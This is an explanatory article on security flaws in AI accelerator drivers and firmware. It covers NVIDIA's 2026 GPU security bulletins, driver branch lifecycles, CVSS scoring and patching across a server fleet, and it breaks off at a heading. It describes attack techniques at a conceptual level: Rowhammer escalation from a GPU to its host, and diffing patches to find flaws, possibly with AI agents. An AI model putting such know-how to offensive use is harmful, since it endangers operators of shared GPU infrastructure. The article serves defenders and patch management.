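# Security of firmware and drivers in AI accelerators

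## What firmware and drivers do in an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the heavy arithmetic of artificial intelligence. The most common kind is the graphics processor (GPU), which NVIDIA and AMD sell. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and many phones contain a small neural processor. The arithmetic units in these chips do nothing until software starts the chip, divides its memory among programs and gives it work. The driver is the part of this software that runs on the host computer. Firmware is the part that runs on small processors inside the chip, on its circuit board or elsewhere in the server.

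Drivers and firmware run with more privileges than the programs that use them. Part of the driver runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can read and change everything on the machine. A flaw there can expose the models and data on an accelerator, and sometimes the whole server. The flaw remains until someone installs a fix or, where no fix is possible, replaces the hardware.

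Many devices need this upkeep. The five largest chip designers had shipped an estimated 20 million or so AI chips by late 2025, about half of them from NVIDIA, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware. The database behind the estimate, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, gives ranges that mostly span a factor of two. It counts chips on delivery, which may be before they enter service, and does not subtract retired ones. It covers only dedicated AI accelerators, so the total excludes phones and gaming cards.

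Growth is easier to measure in computing power than in chips. Epoch AI finds that the capacity designers add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The number of chips grows more slowly because performance per chip has also risen, by about 1.6 times a year over the past decade. Dividing one rate by the other suggests that quarterly shipments grow by a little over half each year. This is a rough estimate, and single quarters can differ widely from it. In Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's TPU through its partner Broadcom rise by about 65% in one quarter, to roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. The total number of chips today must be well above 20 million.

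### One request, from the program to the compute cores

In a chatbot that runs on an NVIDIA GPU, the privileged layers do most of their work when the chatbot's server program starts, before a user's question arrives.

The kernel driver, the part of the driver inside the operating system's kernel, then gives the program a channel, which is a queue for sending work to the GPU. The driver also builds page tables, which map the addresses a program uses to physical locations in the GPU's memory. A program cannot reach memory that its own page tables leave out. When several programs share the GPU, the kernel driver sorts their channels into groups and lists the ones that are ready to run, as *VUDA* (2026) describes, and the GPU schedules its work from that list.

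The kernel driver hands part of this job to the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor inside recent NVIDIA GPUs whose firmware starts and manages the chip. According to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, NVIDIA has in effect split its driver between the host's processor and the GSP. The two parts exchange commands and replies through shared memory. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, intercepted this traffic on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and decoded 1,588 types of command, each of which the firmware has to check.

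Once this is in place, the question itself takes a short route:

1. The server program turns the question into numbers, has them copied into GPU memory and calls CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface, to run the layers of the model.
2. The CUDA runtime library passes the call to the user-mode driver, a closed-source library that runs inside the same program with the same rights. This library translates the call into hardware commands and writes them into a buffer.
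3. The library adds an entry to the channel's queue with the address and length of the new commands. Then it writes the channel's number to a register called the doorbell, which tells the GPU that work is waiting.
4. The GPU fetches the entry, reads the commands and passes them to its copy engines or its compute cores. The cores do the arithmetic and find the model's weights through the page tables.
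5. A last command writes an agreed value to an agreed address. When the program sees that value, it knows that the earlier commands have finished and that it can collect the result.

Neither the kernel driver nor the GSP handles the individual commands in these steps. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) explain in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* that the user-mode driver accesses the doorbell directly, bypassing the kernel for speed. To see the commands, they had to change the kernel driver so that each doorbell write paused the program. On an ordinary machine, then, no privileged software checks each command before it runs. The page tables from the start-up phase, and the hardware that enforces them, keep one customer's program out of another's memory.

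The layers therefore carry very different amounts of trust:

- **The application, the runtime library and the user-mode driver** have only the rights of the user who started them. A customer can swap any of them for code of their own, so the other layers have to treat them as possibly hostile.
- **The kernel driver** keeps programs apart. It allocates GPU memory, writes the page tables and decides which program may reach what.
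- **The GSP firmware** starts the chip, configures it and manages its resources. It takes commands from the kernel driver only, and the kernel driver relies on what comes back.
- **The compute cores** run whatever instructions reach them. The GPU's memory management unit, a piece of hardware, applies the page tables to every access they make.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, calling an attacker privileged on a GPU if they can do what the kernel driver can, such as read any of the GPU's memory or issue control commands.

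### The layers and their updates

GSP firmware is a set of files stored on the host's disk rather than on the chip. NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, in the driver manual, lists these files in a folder named after the driver version. GPUs from the Turing generation of 2018 onward use them by default. NVIDIA's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware* describes the same firmware packaged inside loadable kernel modules. In both cases, a new driver comes with new GSP firmware.

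Some code must already be in the chip to load those files. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include the H100 and the B200, a security processor starts from read-only memory in the silicon as soon as the GPU has power. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver gives this processor the host memory address of the first piece of firmware, the processor checks its signature and runs it, and that firmware then checks and loads the GSP's main firmware. The older Ampere generation has a longer boot process that uses flash memory on the board. Patchew's *nova-core*, draft documentation for a new Linux driver, describes a program stored there that verifies firmware after a reset and loads it onto the GPU's other small processors.

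Servers also contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that can control the server's power, monitor it and rewrite its firmware, even when the server is off. Attackers can sometimes exploit flaws in the BMC over a network.

| Layer | Who issues updates | Restart | What an attacker who controls it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver on the host's disk | The chip's vendor, directly or through a Linux distribution | GPU programs must stop while the new driver loads; operators often restart the whole server | The operating system's full privileges, and with them the data on the host and its accelerators |
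| GSP firmware, shipped with the driver and loaded at start | NVIDIA, usually inside the driver package | As for the driver | The memory of every program on that GPU, plus any host memory the GPU may reach; lasts until the GPU loads clean firmware |
| Board firmware in flash memory | The chip's vendor, or the maker of the card or server | Yes: the GPU needs a reset or the server a power cycle | Influence over how the chip starts and which settings it uses; survives a new operating system |
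| BMC firmware | The server's maker | The BMC restarts; the host can often keep running | Power over the whole server, including the means to reflash other parts of it; survives a new disk |
| Boot code fixed in the silicon | Nobody | No update is possible | Through a flaw in this code, the ability to start forged firmware every time the chip powers up |

Different organisations may maintain different components in the table, even on the same machine. In a common cloud arrangement, the provider assigns a physical GPU to a customer's virtual machine. The customer installs the driver, and the GSP firmware with it, inside that virtual machine, while the provider maintains the board firmware and the BMC. Gu and colleagues, for example, used a test server with two virtual machines on one host, one with driver version 550.54.15 and the other with 570.86.15. A provider that keeps its own layers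 up to date can therefore still have customers on old drivers, and those customers have no way to fix an old BMC.

### What a device can reach: DMA and the IOMMU

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read and write the host's memory without going through the processor. Accelerators depend on it because moving large amounts of data through the processor would be far too slow. But a device using a wrong or malicious address could overwrite anything in memory, including the kernel. The IOMMU is hardware that prevents this by limiting which parts of host memory each device can access.

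**Example – an answer on its way back to the host**

Suppose a model produces an answer of 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) at 4 bytes each, or 8,000 bytes. Host memory is divided into pages of 4,096 bytes, so the driver sets aside two pages and enters them in the IOMMU's table for the GPU. The GPU then writes the answer directly into those pages.

Suppose an attacker has taken over the GPU's firmware and tries to write to a third page, which holds part of the kernel. The IOMMU has no entry for that page, so it blocks the write. Without an IOMMU, or with its protection switched off, the write would go through.

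Even when this protection works, it applies to whole pages, so the GPU can also change whatever the driver keeps in the 192 bytes after the answer. More seriously, the IOMMU checks where a device writes but cannot check what it writes. Lin and colleagues exploited this after taking control of a GPU's memory. They used the GPU to alter data that the driver trusts, in parts of the driver's own memory where the GPU is supposed to write. This caused the driver to write out of bounds in the Linux kernel, which gave them full control of the machine even though the IOMMU was on. The driver itself therefore needs to check everything the GPU returns.

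An administrator of the host can also read and change the GPU's control registers and memory, unless the GPU is in NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which encrypts traffic between a protected virtual machine and the GPU. Someone who rents a GPU in the ordinary mode is therefore trusting everyone who controls the host. Gu and colleagues tried to read the whole 16-megabyte register area of an H100 in steps of 4 bytes, about 4.2 million reads. The share of reads that returned non-zero values was 7.94% in the ordinary mode and 0.02% in the confidential mode.

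### How flaws get names and scores

A CVE is a public identifier for one known security flaw. It consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number, and gives vendors, customers and scanning tools a common name for the flaw. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, cite an example from AI software, CVE-2023-29374. This flaw is in LangChain, a framework that connects language models to other programs, and an attacker could use it to make LangChain's math component run arbitrary Python code.

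The identifier gives no idea of how bad a flaw is. For that, vendors publish a CVSS score, a rating of severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1 of the system, 7.0 to 8.9 counts as high and 9.0 or more as critical. The basic score adds up two things: how much damage a successful attack does, and how easy the attack is. One of the inputs for ease is the position the attacker starts from. A network attack needs only a connection to the machine. A local attack needs the ability to run code on it, or an account there. (There are separate values for attackers on a neighbouring network and for those who can physically touch the device.)

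Classifying an attack as local rather than network changes the score by less than one might expect. For example, a flaw might let someone with an ordinary account take over a machine completely, without tricking anybody and without special conditions. The part of the score that measures damage is about 5.9 in either case, while the part that measures ease of attack is about 1.8 for a local attack and 2.8 for a network one. After rounding up, the local flaw scores 7.8 and the network flaw 8.8, and both count as high.

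Most flaws in GPU drivers are local because a driver takes its requests from programs on the same machine. Busy administrators may be tempted to put off fixing these flaws because they are local.

### Why "local" is weak comfort on rented GPUs

A local attack requires the ability to run code on the target machine. Renting a GPU gives any customer that ability, so an attacker can get it without breaking in, by opening an account and paying for an hour.

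How much an attacker gains from a flaw in the kernel driver depends on how the provider separates its customers. Containers share the host's kernel and therefore its driver, so a flaw there can give one customer control of the whole host, including everyone else's models and data. A customer with their own virtual machine already controls the kernel and driver inside it, so they gain little from the same flaw. To reach other customers, they would need a flaw in a layer outside the virtual machine, or one in the GPU whose effects outlast their rental. How quickly a provider should act on a local driver flaw therefore depends on which arrangement it uses.

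*GPUBreach* shows that permission to run a GPU program can be enough for an attacker to gain access to the whole host. Lin and colleagues ran an ordinary GPU program without special rights and caused errors in the GPU's memory by accessing the same rows repeatedly, a technique called Rowhammer. They used this to gain access to other programs' GPU memory, and then to the host. They attacked an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud providers also rent out, with error correction switched off. They did not attack the faster type of memory in most data-centre GPUs, or GPUs that a provider has split into virtual ones, so the result does not show that every rented GPU is vulnerable.

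An attacker may also get local access without renting anything. Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 malicious models turned up on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in early 2024. Such files can run code when someone loads them. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package under the name of a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, and the installer could pick it instead of the real one. The LangChain flaw can also give an attacker local access if an application passes strangers' text to the faulty component. In each case, a remote attacker gets a program running on a machine with a GPU and can then use a local driver flaw to take over the rest of the machine.

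"Local" describes a real restriction on attackers where a company runs its own models on its own servers, lets outsiders send only text, and checks the software and model files it installs. The basic CVSS score cannot reflect differences between customers, because the vendor sets one score for all of them. CVSS lets each organisation adjust the score to its own circumstances, including the position an attacker starts from, and a provider that rents out GPUs has good reason to do so.

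### Four kinds of remedy

A score indicates how urgent a flaw is, but what the machine's owner has to do depends on where the flaw is. Some flaws need more than one remedy, and changing a setting is often enough until an update is ready.

A driver update fixes the kernel driver, the libraries that programs load and, on NVIDIA GPUs, the GSP firmware. It is the easiest fix to distribute because it arrives like other software, but work on the GPU has to stop while the new version loads. NVIDIA's `nvidia-smi` tool shows the GSP firmware version in use, so an administrator can check that the firmware changed along with the driver.

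A firmware reflash replaces code in the flash memory of the board or the BMC. A driver update does not change this code. To reflash, the owner needs the right file from the right manufacturer and usually has to take the server out of service. If the write fails partway, the board may no longer start.

Changing a setting can close off a flaw without new code, but usually has a drawback. One such setting is error-correcting code (ECC), which detects and repairs memory errors. According to the Linux kernel documentation, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs keep a stored value for such settings, separate from the current one, and apply the stored value at later starts. An administrator who turns on ECC without restarting the GPU may therefore wrongly believe the protection is active. On cards with the type of memory in the RTX A6000, ECC slows work by up to 10% and takes about 6% of the memory. Lin and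 colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default. NVIDIA also documents a setting that turns off the GSP firmware on drivers that allow it. This could avoid a flaw in the firmware, but the host driver then does the same work, and its code may have flaws of its own.

**New hardware** is the only full remedy when the flaw is in boot code fixed in the silicon or in the memory cells, or when the chip lacks a protection. For example, researchers with physical access to a machine have extracted entire models by tapping the unencrypted traffic between its processor and GPU. NVIDIA's encryption for this traffic begins with the Hopper generation, so the owner of an A100, from the generation before, would have to buy a newer GPU to get it.

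## NVIDIA's driver branches and its security bulletins of 2026

NVIDIA maintains several lines of driver versions, called branches, at the same time. A driver update can fix a flaw on a machine only if NVIDIA makes one for the branch that the machine runs. Each branch has a number, and its version numbers start with that number or one close to it. For example, branch R595 includes the Linux driver 595.71.05 and the Windows driver 596.36.

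### Three kinds of branch

NVIDIA has divided its data-centre drivers into three kinds of branch since 2019. The terms below come from NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle*.

| Kind of branch | Intended users | How often a new one starts | Security fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New feature | Early adopters who want to evaluate new functions | About every three months | No stated period |
| Production | Data centres in normal operation | Twice a year | Every quarter, for up to one year |
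| Long-term support | Data centres that want to change branch less often | At least once per chip generation | For three years, on a "reasonable effort basis"; NVIDIA promises quarterly releases for only one year |

A long-term support branch is a production branch that NVIDIA maintains for longer than usual. Ordinary production branches start about every six months and last up to twelve, so an operator who uses them has to change branch at least once a year. Both the old branch and its successor receive fixes during an overlap of roughly six months.

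NVIDIA sometimes ships new feature branches with the installer for its CUDA programming tools, so people can end up on one without meaning to. These branches have no stated support period, so users cannot count on fixes through any particular date. They can still receive fixes, however. NVIDIA's fixed Linux versions in September 2026 included 615.71.09, and Linuxiac's *NVIDIA 615.71 Linux Driver Adds Proton Support for NVIDIA Reflex* (2026) describes 615.71 as a new feature release.

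NVIDIA makes its three-year promise on a "reasonable effort basis", so it does not guarantee that every flaw will get a fix or that a fix will arrive by a certain date. This caution has a technical reason. Engineers usually write a fix for the newest code first and then adapt it to older branches, which is called backporting. Backporting gets harder as the code changes more from the old branch, and some fixes depend on parts that the old branch lacks.

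NVIDIA also promises only "critical security updates" for long-term branches, and it does not define "critical" there. In practice, it has fixed less severe flaws too. In May 2026, it patched a set of flaws in R535, a long-term branch, although none of them had a critical score.

### When a branch expires

When a driver branch expires, NVIDIA stops fixing it, though the driver and GPU keep working as before. Flaws that researchers later find in newer branches often exist in the old code too.

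R570 seems to have stopped receiving security fixes in early 2026. In January, *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* (Underhill, 2026) listed it with R590, R580 and R535 among the Linux branches affected by a flaw in the kernel driver. By May, the fixed versions for data-centre GPUs covered only R595, R580 and R535, according to ASCII.jp's *NVIDIAのGPUドライバーに脆弱性 最新版へアップデートを*. *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), an advisory from OSG, a US consortium for shared research computing, names the same three branches.

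**Example – a driver that looks newer than the fix**

One of the virtual machines that Gu and colleagues tested ran driver 570.86.15. An administrator still using that driver on a data-centre GPU in May 2026 would have found fixed Linux versions 595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01 listed, none of which is in the 570 branch.

Each fixed version number applies only within its own branch, so the 570 driver does not include the fix released for 535, even though 570 is the higher number. The administrator has to move to another branch, and the nearest newer one is R580.

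Switching to another branch changes more of the driver than installing a fix within the same branch, so operators have to do more testing first. Some operators are also unsure whom to ask for help. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, the operator of several Dell GPU servers at a financial company asks whether it has to install the May fix, since the servers have no outside connection. The operator had no support licence from NVIDIA, and Dell had told it to contact NVIDIA directly.

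### The bulletins of January, May and September

A security bulletin is a vendor's notice that lists flaws, the versions they affect and the versions that fix them. NVIDIA's three 2026 bulletins for GPU drivers also cover its virtual GPU (vGPU) software, which divides one GPU among several virtual machines.

| | January | May | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 January | 18 May | 30 September |
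| Flaws in total | 5 | 15 | 114 |
| Rated high or critical | 4 | 9 | 77 |
| Highest score | 7.8 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| Fixed Windows versions | 591.59, 582.28 | 596.36, 582.53, 539.72 | 616.56, 610.88, 582.78 |

For January, Underhill describes four flaws rated high. Two are in the Windows driver, one in the Linux kernel driver, and one in the Virtual GPU Manager, the part of the vGPU software that runs on the host. Windows Central, a news site, counts five flaws in all, so the fifth presumably had a lower rating. The fixed Windows driver versions were 582.28 for older cards, according to Windows Central, and 591.59 for newer ones, according to Zuhair's *This NVIDIA GeForce GPU Update Is a “Must Have”*.

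Press reports differed on the number of flaws in NVIDIA's May bulletin. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* gives 14, while Tom's Guide's *Update your Nvidia GPU drivers now to protect your PC* gives 15, nine of them high severity. The identifiers support 15, since ASCII.jp lists 13 in the driver (eight high and five medium severity) and TechRadar itself mentions two more in the Virtual GPU Manager. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) also lists 15.

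A mistake in the fixed version matters more than one in the total. TechRadar and Tom's Guide both told Windows users to install 569.49 or later, but the fixed version in the newest branch is 596.36. The error probably came from swapping two digits of 596.49, which TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users* gives as the latest driver at the time. Anyone who relied on 569.49 would have mistaken a vulnerable R580 driver for a safe one, because its version number is higher. Linux users face a similar risk. For R580, ASCII.jp lists 580.126.09 for gaming cards but 580.159.03 for workstation and data-centre cards. The higher number is safer to follow and is the only R580 Linux version in Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026), a database record of the May bulletin.

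For September, Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports 98 flaws in the driver, 63 rated high and 35 medium. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'dan eski ekran kartlarına kritik güncelleme* counts one critical flaw, 76 high and 37 medium in the driver and the vGPU software together. The two sets of figures are consistent, and subtracting the first from the second leaves 16 flaws in the vGPU software: one critical, 13 high and two medium. Windows Forum's *NVIDIA GeForce 582.78 Security Driver* (2026) notes that some early reports had added the ratings up to a different total.

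According to Security NEXT, the September driver flaws affect both the kernel driver and firmware. Any fixes to the GSP firmware come with the new driver. The flaws include reads and writes outside the intended memory, missing access checks, and code that treats one type of data as another. The worst of them could let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) gives the fixed Windows versions in the table and several fixed Linux versions, including 615.71.09.

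### The two worst flaws

CVE-2026-24187, the worst flaw of May, is a use-after-free in the Linux driver, a kind of flaw in which a program frees memory but keeps using it. If an attacker puts their own data there in the meantime, the program treats that data as its own. According to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-24187*, a successful attacker might crash the machine, read or change data, gain higher privileges or run code.

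The flaw is local, so an attacker cannot use it over a network. Its score is 8.8, which the UAE Cyber Security Council also gives in an advisory. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, a local flaw can score at most 8.4 unless the damage can spread beyond the component that contains it, which CVSS calls a change of scope. NVIDIA must therefore have decided that the damage from this flaw can spread.

The worst flaw of September, CVE-2026-47574, is in the Virtual GPU Manager for Linux. DonanımHaber notes that it does not affect the ordinary driver for gaming cards. The manager is important to cloud providers because it runs outside the customers' virtual machines and helps to keep them apart. According to Underhill, a customer could use a January flaw in the manager, CVE-2025-33220, to break out of their virtual machine and take over the hypervisor, the software that runs all the virtual machines on the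 host. The flaw affected hypervisors from several suppliers, including VMware vSphere and XenServer.

The score of 9.9 is unusual for this kind of software. Under CVSS 3.1, a local flaw can score at most 9.3, even with a change of scope. If NVIDIA used that version in September, as it did in May, it must have classed CVE-2026-47574 as exploitable over a network.

How urgent each flaw is depends on how a provider divides its machines:

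- A provider that puts customers in containers on a shared Linux host should worry most about CVE-2026-24187.
- A provider that splits GPUs with vGPU software should worry most about CVE-2026-47574.
- A provider that gives each virtual machine a whole GPU does not need the Virtual GPU Manager, and its customers have to update the driver themselves.

Outside organisations rated the May flaws very differently. Cybersecurity Help, a company that publishes its own ratings, put all 15 in its lowest class and said that an attack requires local access. EGI connects research computing centres in Europe, where many users share machines. Its security group called for urgent action on any host that gives access to unprivileged users (EGI SVG, *HIGH risk Nvidia driver vulnerabilities*, 2026). EGI's advice is the better guide for shared clusters, since every user there already has the local access that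 the attack requires.

### Why the number of flaws rose

The total rose from 15 in May to 114 in September. Earlier bulletins were closer in size to May's. For October 2025, Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025101448* (2025) lists six flaws in the Linux driver. The interval from May to September was 135 days, about a quarter longer than the 110 days from January to May, so the extra time cannot explain much of the rise.

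At least some of the 114 flaws fixed in September had probably existed for a long time before anyone reported them, though NVIDIA's programmers may also have introduced many new ones. The September fixes included 582.78, a driver from the R580 branch for cards that are many years old. Windows Forum describes it as a security-only release. R580 may not have contained all 114 flaws, because Security NEXT notes that they differ between environments. But a branch that gets mainly repairs is unlikely to have suddenly gained many new flaws.

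A change in reporting could also raise the total. NVIDIA assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in its own products, so it has some choice over which minor flaws get an identifier and whether a group of related flaws gets one or several. If the rise came from counting more minor flaws, the share with a high rating should have fallen, but in the driver it was 62% in May and 64% in September. This makes a lower threshold unlikely, but NVIDIA could still have split groups of flaws more finely, because that could leave the share unchanged.

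More searching for flaws fits the figures best. The number of flaws grew by about the same factor in both products, from 13 to 98 in the driver and from 2 to 16 in the vGPU software. A wide review of the code would produce this pattern, but a single badly written component would not. In an earlier case, AMD (2025) attributed the discovery of a batch of graphics and accelerator flaws to audits of its own products as well as to outside reports, in a bulletin published in August 2025.

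Before September, NVIDIA was also registering flaws outside the GPU driver at a high rate. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23285* (2025), a page in a public database of flaws, showed in June 2026 that NVIDIA had issued 326 CVE records within 180 days. The bulletins of January and May account for only 20 of those, or about 6%. The rest concerned other products, so the GPU driver may have received attention later than other NVIDIA software.

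AI may have done some of the extra searching. A model can go through a large driver function by function and look for missing checks or memory that the code uses after freeing it. The types of flaw in the September bulletin are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence. January's flaws were similar, and people find the same types by reading code or by using fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected input until it crashes. According to TechRadar, NVIDIA credited researchers from Seoul National University and Binarly, a firmware security company, with reporting some of the May flaws, but such credits don't identify the tools used. On this evidence, more searching is likely the main cause, but AI's share of it is unknown.

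### How a fix helps attackers

Once a vendor publishes a fix, attackers can compare the new driver with the old one to see what changed. If the new version checks the length of a request before copying it, the old version probably did not, and an attacker can try to build a request that exploits the missing check. The bulletin narrows the search by giving the type of flaw and the operating system. The comparison is easier on Linux because NVIDIA publishes the source code of its open kernel modules. Windows drivers and GSP firmware come as machine code, which takes longer to analyse.

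Security-only releases make the comparison simpler, because a normal driver update mixes repairs with new functions and most of its changes have nothing to do with security. Windows Forum reports that 582.78 contained no game or performance updates, so an attacker had much less to sort through. A flaw found this way may also exist in newer branches, where machines without the September update remain exposed.

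The fix can also come out before the bulletin. NVIDIA released the fixed Windows driver 596.36 on 28 April, according to TweakTown, and published the bulletin 20 days later. The advantage of this order is that many users install the new driver before most attackers know it contains a security fix. The drawback is that administrators who install only urgent updates do not know that this one is urgent, while a patient attacker can already compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

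AI reduces the human work this comparison takes. The attacker has to read the changed code, guess what was wrong, write a test program and revise it until it works, and AI agents now do very similar work for programmers every day. A small team of people could study only a few of September's 98 driver flaws at once, but agents with enough computing power could work on all of them in parallel. Turning a crash into reliable control of the kernel is harder than finding the changed line, and a human expert may still have to do part of it. Even so, each flaw takes attackers less work, and operators have less time to install a fix safely.

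There was little sign of attacks on the flaws when NVIDIA's bulletins came out. Underhill reports that in January NVIDIA knew of no attacks and had found no public exploit code. For the May bulletin, Vulners lists an EPSS value of 0.0002, a statistical estimate that the chance of someone exploiting a flaw within the next 30 days is about one in 5,000. But EPSS estimates are based on past attacks, so they may be slow to reflect the change if AI has recently made attacks much easier to write.

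### AMD and Intel

AMD, like NVIDIA, often releases a fix first and describes the flaw later, but its delays can be much longer. Its bulletin of 12 August 2025 includes CVE-2024-36312, a flaw in the MI300X and MI300A data-centre accelerators with a severity score of 8.8. A malicious virtual machine could change a hardware control register that should have been out of its reach, and then read and write the memory of the host and of other customers. AMD had released the fix on 3 December 2024, more than eight months before the bulletin. It had released the fix for CVE-2024-36342, a GPU driver flaw with the same score, four months before the bulletin.

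Customers who install every new version of ROCm, AMD's software for running AI programs on its accelerators, would have had these fixes long before the flaws became public, while those who wait for a bulletin would have been exposed for months without warning. The danger to them depends on whether any attacker had studied the new versions.

Unlike NVIDIA, AMD does not list parallel fixes for older release lines of its MI300X software. For each flaw, it lists a single release that fixes it, such as ROCm 6.3 or 6.4, and owners have to upgrade to that release or a later one. On the older MI210 and MI250, fixing one minor flaw requires both ROCm 6.4 and a separate maintenance update. AMD asks owners of the even older MI100 to contact the company if they need support.

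AMD is more open than most vendors about a flaw it decided not to fix. The flaw is minor, with a score of 3.3, and remains in several older gaming and workstation cards because AMD judged that a repair might make the driver unstable. AMD's bulletin lists it as "No fix planned". This does not affect the data-centre accelerators in the same bulletin.

Comparing two vendors' worst scores can be misleading, because AMD publishes scores under both CVSS 3.1 and the newer 4.0, and the two can differ a lot. Under 4.0, CVE-2024-36352, a flaw in AMD's graphics driver, drops from 8.4 to 6.2, while CVE-2023-31322, a flaw in the security processor of some graphics cards, rises from 8.7 to 9.3, which makes it critical.

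More recent AMD fixes came at different times for different products. In September 2026 AMD disclosed CVE-2026-43603, which lets a program crash the Linux GPU driver. Arghire reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that AMD had released the fix for its Instinct data-centre accelerators in July, but planned to release it for some embedded processors only in October, after the flaw was public.

Intel, which makes the Gaudi AI accelerators, had issued no new advisories that month when Arghire wrote. One month without an advisory is no evidence that Intel's accelerators have fewer flaws, since it could equally mean that Intel had not yet finished its fixes or that fewer people were looking for flaws.

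### Bulletins that software can read

An operator with thousands of servers cannot compare every driver version with a bulletin by hand. NVIDIA therefore also publishes its bulletins on GitHub in formats that programs can process. One is the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard format for listing products, affected versions and fixes. Another is the CVE format, which has one record per flaw. NVIDIA also supplies the bulletins in Markdown, a plain-text format that mainly suits human readers.

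With such a file and a list of its servers, an operator can use a program to find within minutes which machines need an update, without relying on news reports that may have swapped two digits. The program has to compare each driver with the fixed version for its branch. The Vulners record for May lists Linux drivers below 595.71.05, below 580.159.03 and below 535.309.01 as affected. A program that applied the first condition to every branch would flag 580.159.03 as vulnerable, although it contains the fix.

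In a CVE record, a default status applies to any version that the record does not mention. For at least one product in the record for CVE-2026-24187, that default is "unaffected". If such a record leaves out an expired branch, a program may report an unpatched driver from that branch as safe, which is more dangerous than reporting a safe driver as vulnerable. Operators should keep their own list of expired branches and treat every driver from them as vulnerable.

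The entries for the May flaws in AttackerKB, a database that many security teams use, date from 26 May, eight days after the bulletin. A team that relied on them would have started that much later.

NVIDIA's notice about the change is also confusing. The company says it will publish bulletins only on GitHub from 1 October 2026, but also that its existing security website will carry them in parallel. GitHub will cover more product lines over time, which implies that some will be missing at first. For now, operators are safer watching both sites.

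## Testing and installing updates across a fleet of AI servers

A fix protects a server only after the operator installs it. The patch gap is the time between a fix's release and its installation on a given device, and it can differ widely even between servers in the same room. *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, the forum post about NVIDIA's May 2026 bulletin, is a useful example because it lists the driver on every server at the financial company it describes.

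### Eleven servers, five driver versions

The list covers 11 Dell servers with a total of 55 GPUs. They all run Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) 9.8, with five driver versions from three branches. The table compares each driver with the fixed version for its branch in the MITRE record of CVE-2026-24187, the worst flaw of May.

| Dell server | Number | GPUs in each | Driver | Fixed version, May | Update needed |
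|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSS8440 | 1 | 8 A100 | 580.173.02 | 580.159.03 | No |
| DSS8440 | 3 | 8 A100 | 535.261.03 | 535.309.01 | Yes |
| R750xa | 1 | 4 L40S | 535.129.03 | 535.309.01 | Yes |
| R750xa | 1 | 4 L40S | 580.173.02 | 580.159.03 | No |
| R760xa | 1 | 4 H100 NVL | 575.57.08 | None in this branch | Yes, from another branch |
| R760 | 3 | 1 L4 | 580.65.06 | 580.159.03 | Yes |
| XE9680 | 1 | 8 H100 | 580.173.02 | 580.159.03 | No |

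Eight of the 11 servers, holding 35 of the 55 GPUs, needed an update. The three L4 servers are easy to misclassify. Their driver, 580.65.06, is older than the fixed version, 580.159.03, because 65 is less than 159. But a script that compares the versions as text treats the old driver as newer, because the character 6 sorts after 1.

These eight servers were behind well before May. Seven run drivers older than 580.95.05 and 535.274.02, the fixed Linux versions that the UAE Cyber Security Council listed for the October 2025 bulletin. The eighth runs branch R575, which was not on the October list either. The post is undated, but it mentions 580.173.02, which must be newer than 580.167.08, a driver that NVIDIA (2026) released on 15 June. The seven servers had therefore gone without October's fixes for about eight months or more.

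One DSS8440 and one R750xa already have a fixed driver, while other servers of the same models with the same GPUs do not. The operator may have begun a gradual update, or different teams may manage different machines. Either way, the operator can see how 580.173.02 behaves on an A100 and an L40S before installing it on the others.

### The server with no fix in its branch

Driver 575.57.08 is almost certainly affected, because the flaw exists in both the older R535 and the newer R580. The MITRE record doesn't mention R575, so a scanning tool may report this driver as safe.

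The server therefore has to change driver branch, and R580 and R595 both have a fixed driver. But on some GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 NVL, neither driver will start if the board firmware is too old. NVIDIA (2026) sets a minimum firmware version of 96.00.68.00 for one hardware revision in the release notes for 580.159.03, and sets the same minimum for R595 in *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026). Before installing the driver, the operator has to check the hardware revision and firmware version, and may have to reflash the board.

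The operating system is a smaller problem. These servers run RHEL 9.8, but the R580 notes list RHEL 9 only up to version 9.6 and the R595 notes only up to 9.7. Six of the servers already use an R580 driver on 9.8, so the combination evidently runs, though NVIDIA had not listed it as supported in April.

### The same list after September

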